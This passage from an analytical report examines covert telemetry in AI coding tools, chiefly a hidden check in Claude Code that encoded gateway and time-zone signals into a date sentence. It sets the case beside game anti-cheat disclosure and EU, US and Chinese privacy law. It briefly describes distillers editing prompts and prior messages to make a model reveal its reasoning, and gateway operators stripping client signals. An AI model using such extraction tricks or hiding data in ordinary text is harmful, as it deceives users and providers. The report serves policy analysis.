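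There is no sign that the row drove players away. Blizzard reported 3.5 million customers in July 2005, 4.5 million in November and 5.5 million in January 2006, according to Game Developer. But it was also launching the game in new places, including Taiwan, Macau and Hong Kong on 8 November, as Carless (2005) notes in *Blizzard Announces 5 Million WoW Subscribers*. New customers there could have hidden departures elsewhere, so the totals rule out a collapse but not smaller losses.

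Blizzard doesn't appear to have published detection rates from before and after Hoglund's discovery. Glider, a program that played the game automatically, went on sale in June 2005 and had sold about 100,000 copies by 2008. Its sales show that Warden didn't stop cheating. But Glider was already on sale when the dispute began, and its sales don't show whether publicity made Warden easier to evade.

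### Riot's Vanguard

Riot was more open about Vanguard and still surprised Valorant's players. It had explained in a February 2020 blog post why the software needed a kernel driver, according to PC Gamer's *Valorant's anti-cheat system can now be disabled from the taskbar*. In April, players were upset to discover that the driver ran whenever the computer was on. Many people who installed the game had evidently not seen the post.

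Riot responded by adding an icon that showed when Vanguard was running and let players turn it off or uninstall it. Anyone who turned it off had to restart the computer before playing again. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valorant now letting players turn off its anti-cheat when not playing* noted that this didn't really change how Vanguard worked but made players more aware of it. Riot also published a longer explanation and raised the maximum reward for reporting security flaws, according to TechPowerUp's *Valorant Anti-Cheat Software Can Now Be Turned Off* (2020).

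Riot disclosed the first two levels but kept the third, the exact rules, secret. When an update blocked some legitimate players, Riot said only that Vanguard had detected a vulnerability that cheats could exploit. It admitted that this was "a pretty vague statement" but said it did not want to help cheat developers (Palumbo, *Valorant 'Vanguard' Anti-Cheat Can Be Disabled from Tray; Ranked Mode Due Soon*).

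Valorant was a new game, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Riot's older game, League of Legends, is a better test. Riot announced in January 2024 that Vanguard was coming to the game (Ceballos, 2024, *Riot Games Unleashes Vanguard Anti-Cheat*). It explained the software before releasing it, so cheaters had notice. About three months after the release, mirageofpenguins reported the following results on */dev*, a Riot blog.

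| Measure | Before Vanguard | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked games with a cheater using automated play | Above 1% for nearly four years | About 0.5% |
| Games a cheater played before a ban | More than 45 | Fewer than 10 |
| Time that bots spent in the game, per day | More than 1 million hours | Less than 5,000 hours |

Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts for cheating and said fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the bans were wrong, which would be at most 17 accounts. That count leaves out stolen accounts and people who bought or borrowed banned hardware, and it depends on Riot recognising its own mistakes. The figures show that a company can announce intrusive monitoring months ahead and still sharply reduce cheating. But Vanguard was much more powerful than the old program, so they can't show how it would have done if Riot had kept it secret.

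The bots disappeared because League of Legends refused connections from computers without Vanguard, not because of a hidden test. Knowing about this requirement didn't help a bot meet it. Riot also publishes the exact security settings that let Vanguard run only during games. Koskinas explains in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that these settings help Windows defend itself, so cheating is harder for a cheater who complies. A company can safely publish a rule in full when following it makes misuse harder.

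Secrecy matters more for catching cheats that get past such requirements. mirageofpenguins says that much of the secrecy around Vanguard is necessary, and that the remaining delay before a ban is mostly deliberate. Cheat developers could learn from an immediate ban which version Riot had detected. Riot keeps the method and timing secret, but players still know that Vanguard is running and that cheating leads to a ban.

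### Steam's labels

In October 2024, Valve began requiring developers who sell games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, to state on a game's store page if it uses kernel-level anti-cheat software. Disclosing other kinds of anti-cheat software is optional. Buyers can therefore see the disclosure before paying, which neither Blizzard's licence nor Riot's blog post ensured.

The rule covers the existence of the software and its level of access. It doesn't require developers to list what the software reads or how it identifies a cheat, so it gives cheat makers almost no new information.

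Valve has not published figures on how the labels affected sales or cheating, but some labelled games have still sold very well. EA said Battlefield 6 sold more than seven million copies in the three days after its release in October 2025. That total includes consoles, where Steam's rule doesn't apply, and the game might have sold more without the label.

### Anger and changed behaviour

People may complain about monitoring and keep using the product, or leave without complaining. Most of the evidence about coding agents consists of complaints. Replies to Anthropic's Fable announcement ranged from praise for the new notices to a claim that the company had burned its users' trust "to the ground", but they don't show how many people cancelled a subscription.

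The same is true of the check in Claude Code. The forecasts that Stan reported include no count of people who actually switched to a Chinese tool. Alibaba banned Claude Code, but a ban by an employer that Anthropic accuses of misuse is weak evidence of what individual developers would choose. Belanger argued that losing users' trust would probably do serious harm to Anthropic's business when cheaper models are available, but this is a prediction. No published figures show a fall in the use of Claude Code after 30 June.

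Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% were using or planning to use AI tools, although only 33% trusted the accuracy of the answers and 46% distrusted it. Developers evidently use tools they don't fully trust. However, the question was about accuracy, and programmers can check an answer by running the code, but few can check what the client sends. For players, the evidence is mostly interviews and forum posts.

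Experiments more clearly separate the effects of telling people about monitoring beforehand from the effects of their finding out later. In *Noticing Notice* (2007), Good, Grossklags and colleagues gave 222 people a choice of programs to install, some of which contained spyware. Showing people a short summary before installation, in addition to the licence, significantly reduced the number who installed the programs. When people saw the summary after installing, a significant number removed the program. Many people installed the programs despite the summary and later regretted it.

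A clear notice can therefore drive users away, which gives a company a reason to be vague that is unrelated to catching misuse. A coding agent may lose fewer users, because a developer may need Claude Code for work, while the people in the experiment could easily do without the programs.

The effect of a notice also depends on what it reveals. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, found that explaining why someone was seeing an ad made the ad less effective if the company had inferred something about them or got the information from another website. People were more accepting when the company used information they had given it themselves. On this evidence, users would probably have reacted badly to a notice that Claude Code used the time zone to guess whether they were in China, because it would have disclosed an inference.

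Discovery of undisclosed monitoring may do more lasting damage to trust. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had people play a repeated game in which they could entrust money to a partner. When the partner behaved badly without deceiving them, trust recovered after a run of good behaviour. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology and a promise. Anthropic left its check out of the documentation, which is a less direct form of deception than a false promise, and a customer's relationship with a company differs from a game between two people. The experiment still gives companies a reason to consider, before they choose secrecy, the damage that discovery could do.

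### What would settle the question

A company would need to publish detection rates from before and after it announced a check. The number of flags alone would be misleading, because it can fall either when people learn to evade the check or when they stop misusing the service.

To tell these apart, the company needs a second source of evidence, such as misuse it confirmed from payment records and requests on its servers. The following numbers are invented.

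| Period | Misusing accounts confirmed on the server | Of these, flagged by the client | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before the announcement | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Month after, if people evade the check | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24% |
| Month after, if people stop misusing the service | 4,000 | 2,400 | 60% |

Flags fall from 6,000 to 2,400 in both the second and third rows. In the second, disclosure has made the check ineffective, while in the third it has cut misuse by more than half. A real result would probably be a mixture of the two, and neither source of evidence would count people who evaded both. The company would also have to track the figures for several months, because people need time to adapt.

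Anthropic described its new defences publicly when it reported its October results on how they affected distillation, so those results don't show whether disclosure helped distillers recover. Figures for the months after publication would show this.

Measuring trust would take a similar comparison. Anthropic could report how many gateway users and how many direct users stopped using Claude Code in the weeks after 30 June. If gateway users left at a much higher rate, the check would be a likely reason, because only they were exposed to it. Customers in China and employees of companies that had banned the tool would need to be counted separately, since many of them had little choice.

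## What privacy and consumer law allow

Secrecy also carries a legal risk. European and Chinese law generally require a company to tell people what it collects about them, and American consumer law prohibits misleading omissions. No court or regulator is known to have decided whether Claude Code's hidden check broke any of these laws, so this analysis of the check is based on statutes, official guidance and rulings in other cases. The check was probably unlawful in the European Union. An American case would be harder to win, and Anthropic's refusal to serve people in China complicates any case there.

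### Reading a user's device in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects people's devices as well as their personal data. Article 5(3), the rule behind cookie banners, covers more than cookies, according to Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice*. A company needs the user's consent, based on clear and comprehensive information, before it stores anything on the device or accesses information already stored there. It doesn't need consent if it does this only to transmit a communication, or if doing so is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

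The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interpreted this rule in its Guidelines 2/2023 and adopted the final version in October 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)*, the guidelines build on an earlier opinion about device fingerprinting and cover newer techniques, including local processing, in which a program works something out on the user's device. If the program then sends the result to its maker's server, the board treats this as access to the device. The hidden check fits that description well, because the client compared the gateway's address with its lists on the user's machine and reported only the category.

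Some lawyers think the board goes too far. LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024) calls its approach extremely expansive, and Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that its wide definitions of "information" and "access" may have unintended consequences. The guidelines don't bind courts, so Anthropic could argue for a narrower reading. But taking the time zone and a network address from someone's computer is close to the ordinary meaning of access, and a court could reach the same result as the board without relying on the broader parts of the guidelines.

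Anthropic's better argument is that the service needed the settings. The client can't send a request without the gateway's address, and it needs the time zone to give the model today's date. However, the exception depends on what a company uses the information for, and the check used the same settings to look for resellers and distillers. Claude Code worked without the check in version 2.1.90 and again after Anthropic removed it, so the check probably wasn't strictly necessary for the programming work the user had requested.

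European regulators accept some security measures under this exception. Their 2012 guidance allows cookies that detect repeated failed logins, because these protect a service the user asked for. By analogy, a company could justify a client that detects a stolen credential being used on an unfamiliar machine. The analogy is weaker for a resale check, which mainly protects the company.

It also matters how many of the marks reached Anthropic, which a regulator could establish only from the company's server logs.

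Regulators enforce the rule against installed apps as well as websites. Gibson Dunn's *European Data Protection Newsletter* reports that the French regulator, CNIL, fined two companies in a retail group a total of €7 million in October 2026 for using a tracker in a mobile app without users' consent. CNIL was acting on a complaint from the privacy group noyb and had inspected the app in March 2024.

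### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are rewriting the consent rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to privacy and data laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the Council's text would exempt only six purposes from the consent requirement. For any other purpose, a company that was refused consent would have to wait four months before asking again.

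Companies that monitor for misuse would want to be allowed to prevent and detect fraud without users' consent. A draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let them do so, provided that this didn't override users' rights. But the six purposes that Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, lists from the October text don't include fraud. They do include the technical security of the service or of the user's device. A check for stolen credentials might fit that purpose, but a check for distillation would require a very broad reading of it.

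None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its position, which Cornelißen, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, expects in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Under the Council's text, member states would then have 24 months from the law's entry into force to change their national rules. Even a quick agreement would therefore be unlikely to change the consent rule in practice before 2029, too late to excuse a check that ran in 2026.

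### The GDPR's legitimate-interest test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if a company handles information about an identifiable person. Three bits about a gateway and a time zone don't identify anyone by themselves, but they would probably count as personal data if Anthropic received them with an email address or a personal account, because it could link them to someone. The link is weaker when all of an employer's developers share one account and the client has no email address to send.

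A company also needs a legal ground for using personal data. Anthropic could not rely on consent, because nobody knew about the check. The most plausible ground is legitimate interest. To rely on it, a company must pursue a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for that interest, and make sure that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Anthropic could probably show that it has a legitimate interest. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention as one, and many of the accounts involved in resale and distillation were fraudulent. The EU's Court of Justice also accepted in 2024 that even a purely commercial interest can qualify if it's lawful.

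Necessity is harder to establish, because Anthropic must show that less intrusive means couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose as effectively. Its earlier success in tracing distillers from its servers weakens its case. It could argue that it needed to identify others sooner, but it has the burden of proof and has published no results from the check.

A regulator weighing the interests on each side would look at what users could reasonably expect, how much data the company collected, and how this affected users. It helps Anthropic that it collected little data and that the client didn't read files for the check. But users had no reason to expect that a date sentence contained a report on their network settings, and a wrong flag could conceivably have led to someone losing an account. Staff could also discriminate if they treated a Chinese time zone as a sign of nationality or ethnic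 origin. The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, but a time zone alone doesn't reveal it.

A January 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice considerably weakens Anthropic's position. The French railway SNCF had required customers buying tickets online to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The court held that a company can't rely on legitimate interest if it didn't tell customers what that interest was when it collected their data. It added that a risk of discrimination can also defeat the company's claim. Concealing the interest can therefore remove the legal ground for collecting the data, as well as breach the separate duty to inform people.

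### What Anthropic had told its users

Anthropic has a partial answer in its *Privacy Policy*, which states that a user's device automatically sends certain technical data, such as its network address, connection information and "time zone setting". The policy included this wording by December 2025, months before Anthropic released the check, so the company had already told users that it might receive their time zone.

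The GDPR also requires a company to explain in plain language why it wants the data and on what legal ground. Privacy policies often say that a company may use technical data to prevent fraud and abuse, and Anthropic could argue that this general wording is enough to cover a user's time zone. That argument is weaker for the gateway, because someone reading about routine connection data wouldn't learn that the client was classifying their gateway. Deliberately disguising the information also makes it harder to describe as routine.

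People have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest, but they can't use it if they don't know about the processing. In March 2026, the EDPB launched a joint enforcement effort on the duty to inform people about processing, involving 25 national authorities, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). There is no sign that this effort has looked at Claude Code.

The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Automatically closing an account because a request was marked might qualify, although the effect would be far more significant for a freelance programmer than for a hobbyist. Marking the request does not qualify by itself. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the rule to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud, after finding that the human review was little more than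 symbolic.

A company can still make such an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, but it must offer human review and a chance to contest the result. Anthropic's appeals process might not be enough for a user who didn't know about the check. The Commission had proposed changing the rule on automated decisions, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first draft appeared to have dropped the change.

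### The complaints that come closest

In April 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Austria against the game publisher Ubisoft. A customer had bought Far Cry Primal, a single-player game, and found he had to go online and log in to play. noyb's *Like to play alone?* (2025) says the game connected to external servers 150 times in 10 minutes and that the recipients of his data included Google, Amazon and the software company Datadog. Ubisoft also recorded when he started the game, how long he played and when he stopped.

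Ubisoft told the customer that it only checked ownership when the game started, and referred him to its licence agreement and privacy policy for everything else. noyb replied that the online shop Steam had already confirmed the purchase, and that a hidden offline mode proved the connection was unnecessary. It also argued that checking ownership at launch couldn't explain why Ubisoft collected data during play. It asked the Austrian authority to declare the processing unlawful, order Ubisoft to delete the data and stop, and consider a fine, which noyb calculated could reach €92 million.

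Ubisoft said it was looking into the complaint and was committed to protecting players' data, according to Twogpedia's *Ubisoft Cornered* (2025). The authority does not appear to have published a decision. If it accepts noyb's reasoning, companies will find it harder to defend monitoring when their products work without it. Claude Code would also work without the check. But unlike Ubisoft's game, which collected data throughout play and didn't need a server, Claude Code needs a model, which normally runs on one.

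The dispute over YouTube's ad-blocker detection is closer to the hidden check in purpose, since YouTube was also checking users' devices for signs that they were avoiding its terms. In October 2023, the privacy consultant Alexander Hanff complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that YouTube ran a script in people's browsers to detect ad blockers without the consent that Article 5(3) requires. Search Engine Land's *YouTube’s ad blocker crackdown could be breaking EU privacy laws* quotes him as calling such scripts "spyware" and reports that Google, YouTube's owner, denied the charge. Roth (2023) reported for The Verge that the Irish regulator had acknowledged the complaint and that YouTube had promised to cooperate.

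Hanff asked the European Commission about ad-blocker detection in 2016, and Bitdefender's *YouTube could be in hot water with EU* reports his view that the EU had already found it intrusive. In 2017 the Commission proposed letting websites check for ad blockers without consent, but the proposal never became law. Hanff can argue that nobody would need a new exception if the law already allowed the practice, while YouTube can argue that the Commission considered it reasonable.

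Hanff filed his complaint more than three years ago, and no ruling is known. YouTube's users found out about the detection because the site showed them a message asking them to turn off their ad blockers, while Claude Code's users saw no notice.

The same complainant, Hanff, has also brought a case against Anthropic over a different product. On 27 April 2026, he complained to Malta's data protection authority that the Claude desktop app for Mac had installed small configuration files in the folders of seven web browsers without asking. The files gave browser extensions he hadn't installed advance permission to communicate with a helper program outside the browser's protections. On his blog, That Privacy Guy, he counted 18 occasions when this happened between 9 March and 27 April and said that the app continued after he sent Anthropic a written demand to stop.

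The Maltese authority hasn't decided whether Anthropic did anything wrong. It passed the complaint to Ireland on 5 May, because Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is responsible for personal data from European users. It declined to investigate the ePrivacy part, saying that Maltese law covers only companies established in Malta, and advised Hanff to take that part directly to the Irish regulator. He argues that this leaves him with no remedy, because the Irish regulator had turned away his earlier ePrivacy complaint on the ground that he didn't live in Ireland. He said he would complain to the European Commission about Malta.

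Users of Claude Code could run into the same problem. The GDPR lets one national authority lead a case against a company that operates across the EU, but that system does not cover the consent rule in Article 5(3). A strong complaint under that rule could therefore stall in a dispute over which authority should hear it.

No complaint, lawsuit or official privacy inquiry over Claude Code's hidden check is publicly known, and China's security warning was not a ruling on a privacy claim. It is less clear whether anyone has taken legal action over Grok Build or ZCode. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, but the entry is not an official finding. Software generated its text, and the explanation for listing the incident describes an unrelated case, in which a boss harmed employees' mental health by relying on AI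 projections.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies mainly on a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. It considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

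Deception is the more promising legal claim against the hidden check. Anthropic documented in detail what Claude Code sent, and a reasonable reader might have assumed that the documentation was complete. The anger in June is some evidence that the omission mattered to customers, though the FTC would want to know whether they would have chosen differently had they known about the check. In its defense, Anthropic could point out that its privacy policy mentions time zones.

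A disclosure in the small print doesn't always protect a company. In 2009, the FTC brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded details from secure sessions, including online bank statements and shopping baskets. Sears had described this in a long licence agreement, but the FTC alleged that the disclosure should have been more prominent. Sears settled and agreed to destroy the data. Its software collected far more than Claude Code's check, so the case is a useful guide to notice but not to how seriously the FTC would treat three bits.

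Unfairness would be hard to prove. Users couldn't reasonably avoid a check they didn't know about, but sending three bits causes little injury by itself. A developer who lost work because of a wrong flag would have a more concrete complaint, but nobody has shown that this happened. The injury was clearer in the FTC's Sony BMG case, where the software made customers' computers less secure.

Grok Build would be a stronger deception case because it uploaded files despite two controls that users might have relied on. If xAI had told users that either control would protect their files, the FTC could compare that promise with what the software did, rather than having to infer a false impression from silence.

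The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can get an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. State attorneys general can act under their states' consumer laws, as New Jersey did against ESEA.

About 20 states also have general privacy laws. California's requires larger businesses to tell people, at or before collection, what categories of personal information they collect and why. The collection must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Unlike most state privacy laws, California's law protects people acting as employees, which matters for a tool that many people use at work. But it doesn't generally require consent to collect a time zone, and individuals can sue under it mainly over data breaches.

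Most of the other state laws explicitly leave companies free to detect and respond to fraud, security incidents and illegal activity. These exemptions are much broader than the exceptions in Article 5(3), and they would cover much of what Anthropic said it was doing. Anthropic would still have to show that the data were relevant to one of those purposes, and an exemption from a privacy law would not protect it from a deception claim.

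### Consent in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no general legitimate-interest ground. A company usually needs consent unless it must use the information to perform a contract or meet a legal duty, or another specific exception applies. Consent has to be informed, voluntary and explicit. Before collecting the information, the company must say who it is, what it will collect, why, how it will use the information and how long it will keep it, and Anthropic did not make these disclosures for the check.

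It's less certain that the Chinese law applied, because Anthropic says it doesn't serve people in China. But the law also covers foreign companies that analyse the behaviour of people there, and that may be enough. The check for mainland Chinese time zones was designed partly to find people in China, so Anthropic's effort to keep them out could have brought it under the law. Its best reply would be that it recorded a computer setting and did not study anyone's behaviour.

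The exception for contracts would be hard for Anthropic to use, because it would have to argue that it needed the information to perform a contract with someone whom its own terms bar from the service. A developer outside China would generally have no claim under this law.

ZCode would be simpler to judge, because Z.ai is a Chinese company that offers its product in China. Version history normally includes the name and email address of everyone who has changed the code. An uploaded archive would therefore include these details for the user's colleagues, who may never have installed ZCode and so can't have consented by accepting its terms. Grok Build would have a similar problem under the GDPR if it uploaded projects from Europe.

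| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before reading a setting to look for misuse | Normally required | Generally not required | Usually required if the setting is personal information |
| Room for fighting fraud | Accepted as an interest, subject to necessity and balance | Broad exemptions in most state privacy laws | No general exemption for a company's own interests |
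| Largest fine under the main law | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the GDPR | Usually none for a first violation of the FTC's general ban | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

### The companies' best legal arguments

Fraud prevention is the strongest argument, since all of these legal systems recognise fraud as a harm. But a company has to show that the conduct it was looking for was fraud. Opening thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen cards is plainly fraud. A developer who buys cheap access without knowing that the seller is unauthorised may only be breaking a contract, and the legal status of distillation is unsettled. The hidden check couldn't distinguish between these people. In the EU, fraud prevention is also a stronger argument under the GDPR than under Article 5(3), which has no exception for it.

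Security is a narrower argument, and it is strongest when the check protects the person whose device the company is reading, for example against someone using a stolen password. Anthropic could say that resale endangers customers too, but it didn't use the check to warn customers that their reseller might be selling their code.

Contract terms would help a company that had been open about its monitoring. Users of Claude Code agree not to resell access or use it from barred regions, and they can reasonably expect some enforcement. But agreeing to a rule doesn't mean agreeing to a search for violations. Slashdot's *Privacy Advocate Challenges YouTube's Ad Blocking Detection Scripts Under EU Law* (2023) quotes Hanff's stronger argument about YouTube, that any contract terms restricting Europeans' right to limit access to their devices would be "void and unenforceable".

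No court is known to have endorsed that argument in the YouTube case, and people can consent to access if the company asks properly. A company might therefore try to make consent to monitoring a condition of using the tool. Under the GDPR, that consent may not count as freely given if the monitoring isn't necessary for the service. If the company instead lets users refuse and keep using the tool, resellers will refuse. This makes lawful monitoring difficult in Europe, and it would have done so even if Anthropic had announced the check.

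The argument that the check collected very little data is persuasive in the GDPR's balance of interests. In the United States, collecting so little makes substantial injury hard to prove. It would probably also reduce a fine. But the argument fails under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which sets no minimum amount of data. The files in Hanff's complaint about the desktop app were only 411 bytes each, and he argues that every installation was a separate violation. The Irish regulator may disagree with him on other points, but the size of the files is unlikely to be a defence.

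## Whether less intrusive measures would be enough

Under EU law, it matters whether a company could reasonably have achieved the same result by less intrusive means, and the question is worth asking outside Europe too. If Anthropic could have caught the same resellers and distillers without a hidden check, it had little reason to expose ordinary users to the check's risks.

The table compares the hidden check with other ways of detecting misuse. It excludes published source code, readable logs and outside audits because they let people find out what a company is doing but don't detect misuse.

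| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it reveals about users | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden check in Claude Code | Listed gateways and Chinese time zones | Direct connections and unlisted gateways | Up to three bits per request | Only by taking the client apart |
| Account, payment and network data on the server | Groups of linked accounts | Small resellers, and individuals behind a shared account | Little that the company doesn't already hold | No |
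| Automatic analysis of requests on the server | Patterns typical of distillation, and dangerous requests | Misuse that looks like ordinary work | Potentially everything the user sends | No |
| Identity and business verification | Who holds the account | Whoever is actually using it | Identity documents or company records, sometimes a picture of the face | Users know it happens, but not how the company keeps the copies |
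| Documented telemetry field | The same as the hidden check | The same, plus anyone who alters the field | The same three bits | Yes for what the client sends, no for how the company uses it |
| Analysis of conversations in aggregate | Patterns across many users | Rare misuse | Summaries, though a model processes the full text | The method is public, but outsiders can't check how the company applies it |

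### The unnamed replacement

The most direct evidence that Anthropic could do without the check is Shihipar's statement that stronger measures had already replaced it. He worked on the product, so he was in a position to know, but he had a reason to make the removal sound routine.

But he didn't name the measures or report their results, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they are less intrusive. They might even run in the client. His statement also doesn't show that Anthropic had an equally good alternative in April, when it released the check.

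In September, Anthropic wrote that it had strengthened its classifiers for detecting distillation alongside the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. The date fits Shihipar's account, but Anthropic hasn't said that these were the measures he meant. Whichever measures he meant, they didn't stop distillation immediately, since DeepSeek's operators had more than 12 million exchanges with Claude over 14 days in July.

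Some of Anthropic's newer defences don't need any information about the user. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary is less useful for training another model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its developer service from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Distillers had used such edits to make the model reveal its reasoning.

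Measures like these make copying less valuable without identifying the person doing it. But legitimate developers also get only the summary and can no longer edit those parts of a conversation. The measures do little against resale, because a reseller's customers mostly want working code rather than a record of how Claude arrived at it.

### What the server can see

Anthropic was already using server-side data to find distillers before it released the hidden check. In February, it said it had identified DeepSeek's accounts by their synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

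The content of the requests also mattered. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like an attempt to collect training data.

Anthropic has to compare accounts because each one may look normal by itself. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. If it spread them evenly across the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in its network, each account sent fewer than six a day. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 requests a day per account. Alibaba's reached roughly 860 at its peak, but a coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, so a busy developer could plausibly send hundreds a day.

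Server-side monitoring can also expose a reseller without a signal from the client. Anthropic found an account that was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was newly opened with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A company can check all of this without reading messages, though Anthropic may have needed to read some to count the customers.

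Checks on the server are weaker against a small, careful reseller. Someone who sells access to five friends through one properly paid account creates no network of fake accounts to uncover. The hidden check could have marked that person's gateway only if it was on one of the lists or its address contained one of the keywords. A private gateway for five people probably wouldn't have met either condition.

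Outsiders can't verify any of this monitoring. Anthropic reports the campaigns it caught but can't count the ones it missed. A user who wants to know which payment or network data counted against them knows no more than one whose client carried a hidden check. Monitoring on the server has the advantage that the company examines records it already has, on its own machines.

### Checking who the customer is

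Identity verification is more direct. Anthropic demands it from accounts suspected of resale or use from a barred country. In February, the company said it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Checking these groups is less intrusive than demanding a passport from every customer.

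Identity verification is still far more intrusive than three bits for the people it affects. A government document shows a person's full name, date of birth and photograph, and many verification services also ask for a live picture of the person's face. If these details leak, people can't change them the way they can change a password.

Identity documents collected by companies sometimes leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that attackers had broken into a company handling its customer support, and that photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents might have been exposed. Many of these users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. A developer whom an AI company wrongly suspects of resale would similarly be handing over a passport to correct the company's mistake.

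Verification also misses a lot. Anthropic reports that proxy services open accounts with false identities and often use credentials stolen from real companies, which would already have passed any check. Business verification can establish who owns a firm, but MiniMax ran its resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. Checking the account holder also doesn't identify the people behind a gateway, the gap the hidden check was supposed to fill.

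Checking users' identities makes more sense for a small number of dangerous abilities. After reviewing cases of biological research, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't tell a drug researcher from a weapons researcher by the text alone. Applicants to such a programme know what they are giving up and what they get in return. That doesn't justify demanding the same documents from someone fixing a login bug.

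### A field that everyone can read

Thereallo's suggestion, a documented telemetry field, is the closest substitute for the hidden check. It would collect the same information without further reducing users' privacy. Users would know about it, and employers could explain an unusual gateway before anyone suspended their account.

The main weakness of a documented field is that gateway operators would know about it too, and they control the traffic. An operator like DeepSeek, which already searched incoming requests for signs of Claude Code, could presumably find the field and remove or falsify it.

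Operators could also read the hidden check's marks, so Anthropic mainly gained time from secrecy, and it hasn't shown that the time was useful. A documented field would still catch careless resellers but would do little against a laboratory with its own engineers.

### Open-source clients

OpenAI has published the source code of its Codex command-line tool since April 2025, so anyone can read what the client collects and how it changes from one version to the next. A company could still put a check for gateways in a public client, but it would be hard to keep secret for long. Schmalbach had to compare compressed versions of Claude Code to find out when its check was added, whereas a public repository would normally show the change.

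The other two companies published their clients' code only after getting caught. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) describes the backlash against Grok Build, including one user's report that the tool had uploaded their password manager database, photos and documents after they ran it in their home directory. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded, and xAI released the code within about a day. Z.ai published ZCode's code on 21 September, three days after ferstar's findings.

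All three tools show the limits of open code. People who read the published code still have to trust that the program they install was built from it, or build it themselves. They also can't see what happens on the server. Codex's client was open when OpenAI switched some users to an older model in February 2026, but those users could not have learned from the client's code which requests had triggered the switch.

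Remote configuration is another gap. 吕 (2026) reports in *一个313MB加密包，撕开智谱等AI编程工具安全暗门* that xAI turned off Grok Build's uploads by changing a setting on its servers. This was quick and protected people who hadn't updated. But a company that can switch a function off this way can usually switch it back on, unless it also removes the code from the client.

Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that ferstar confirmed the upload code was gone, but that ZCode's published repository contained only two commits, the recorded steps by which programmers change a project. Readers can check the current version but can't use the repository to see when the upload code arrived or how it changed. There are innocent reasons for leaving out the history, which might contain passwords or customers' details, but Z.ai had collected the project histories of its own users.

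### Logs of what leaves the machine

A log of outgoing data would help people who can't read code. Ideally it would list each destination, how much data was sent there and the content itself, recorded before encryption makes it unreadable.

A list of transfer sizes alone would have been enough to expose Grok Build's uploads. A researcher called cereblab recorded the tool's traffic as it worked on a 12-gigabyte test repository. As 吕 reports, the client sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and about 5.1 gibibytes to storage through a separate channel, nearly 28,000 times as much. The researcher rebuilt the whole repository from the recorded traffic and found files that the model had never read.

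The ZCode case shows why sizes aren't always enough. ferstar couldn't open the encrypted archive on the disk, but learned what it contained from the unencrypted list of files next to it. More than half of the archive was cached copies of large files, and about 30% was the record of changes to the project.

A log would have been a poor defence against Claude Code's check. Even if it had recorded the full text of every request, almost everyone would have read the altered date sentence as an ordinary date. Logs are good at revealing large transfers and unfamiliar destinations, but a few bits hidden in normal text are more likely to be found by examining the source code. A log that the client writes about itself also depends on the company's honesty, so independent recordings like cereblab's are stronger evidence.

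### Z.ai's promises

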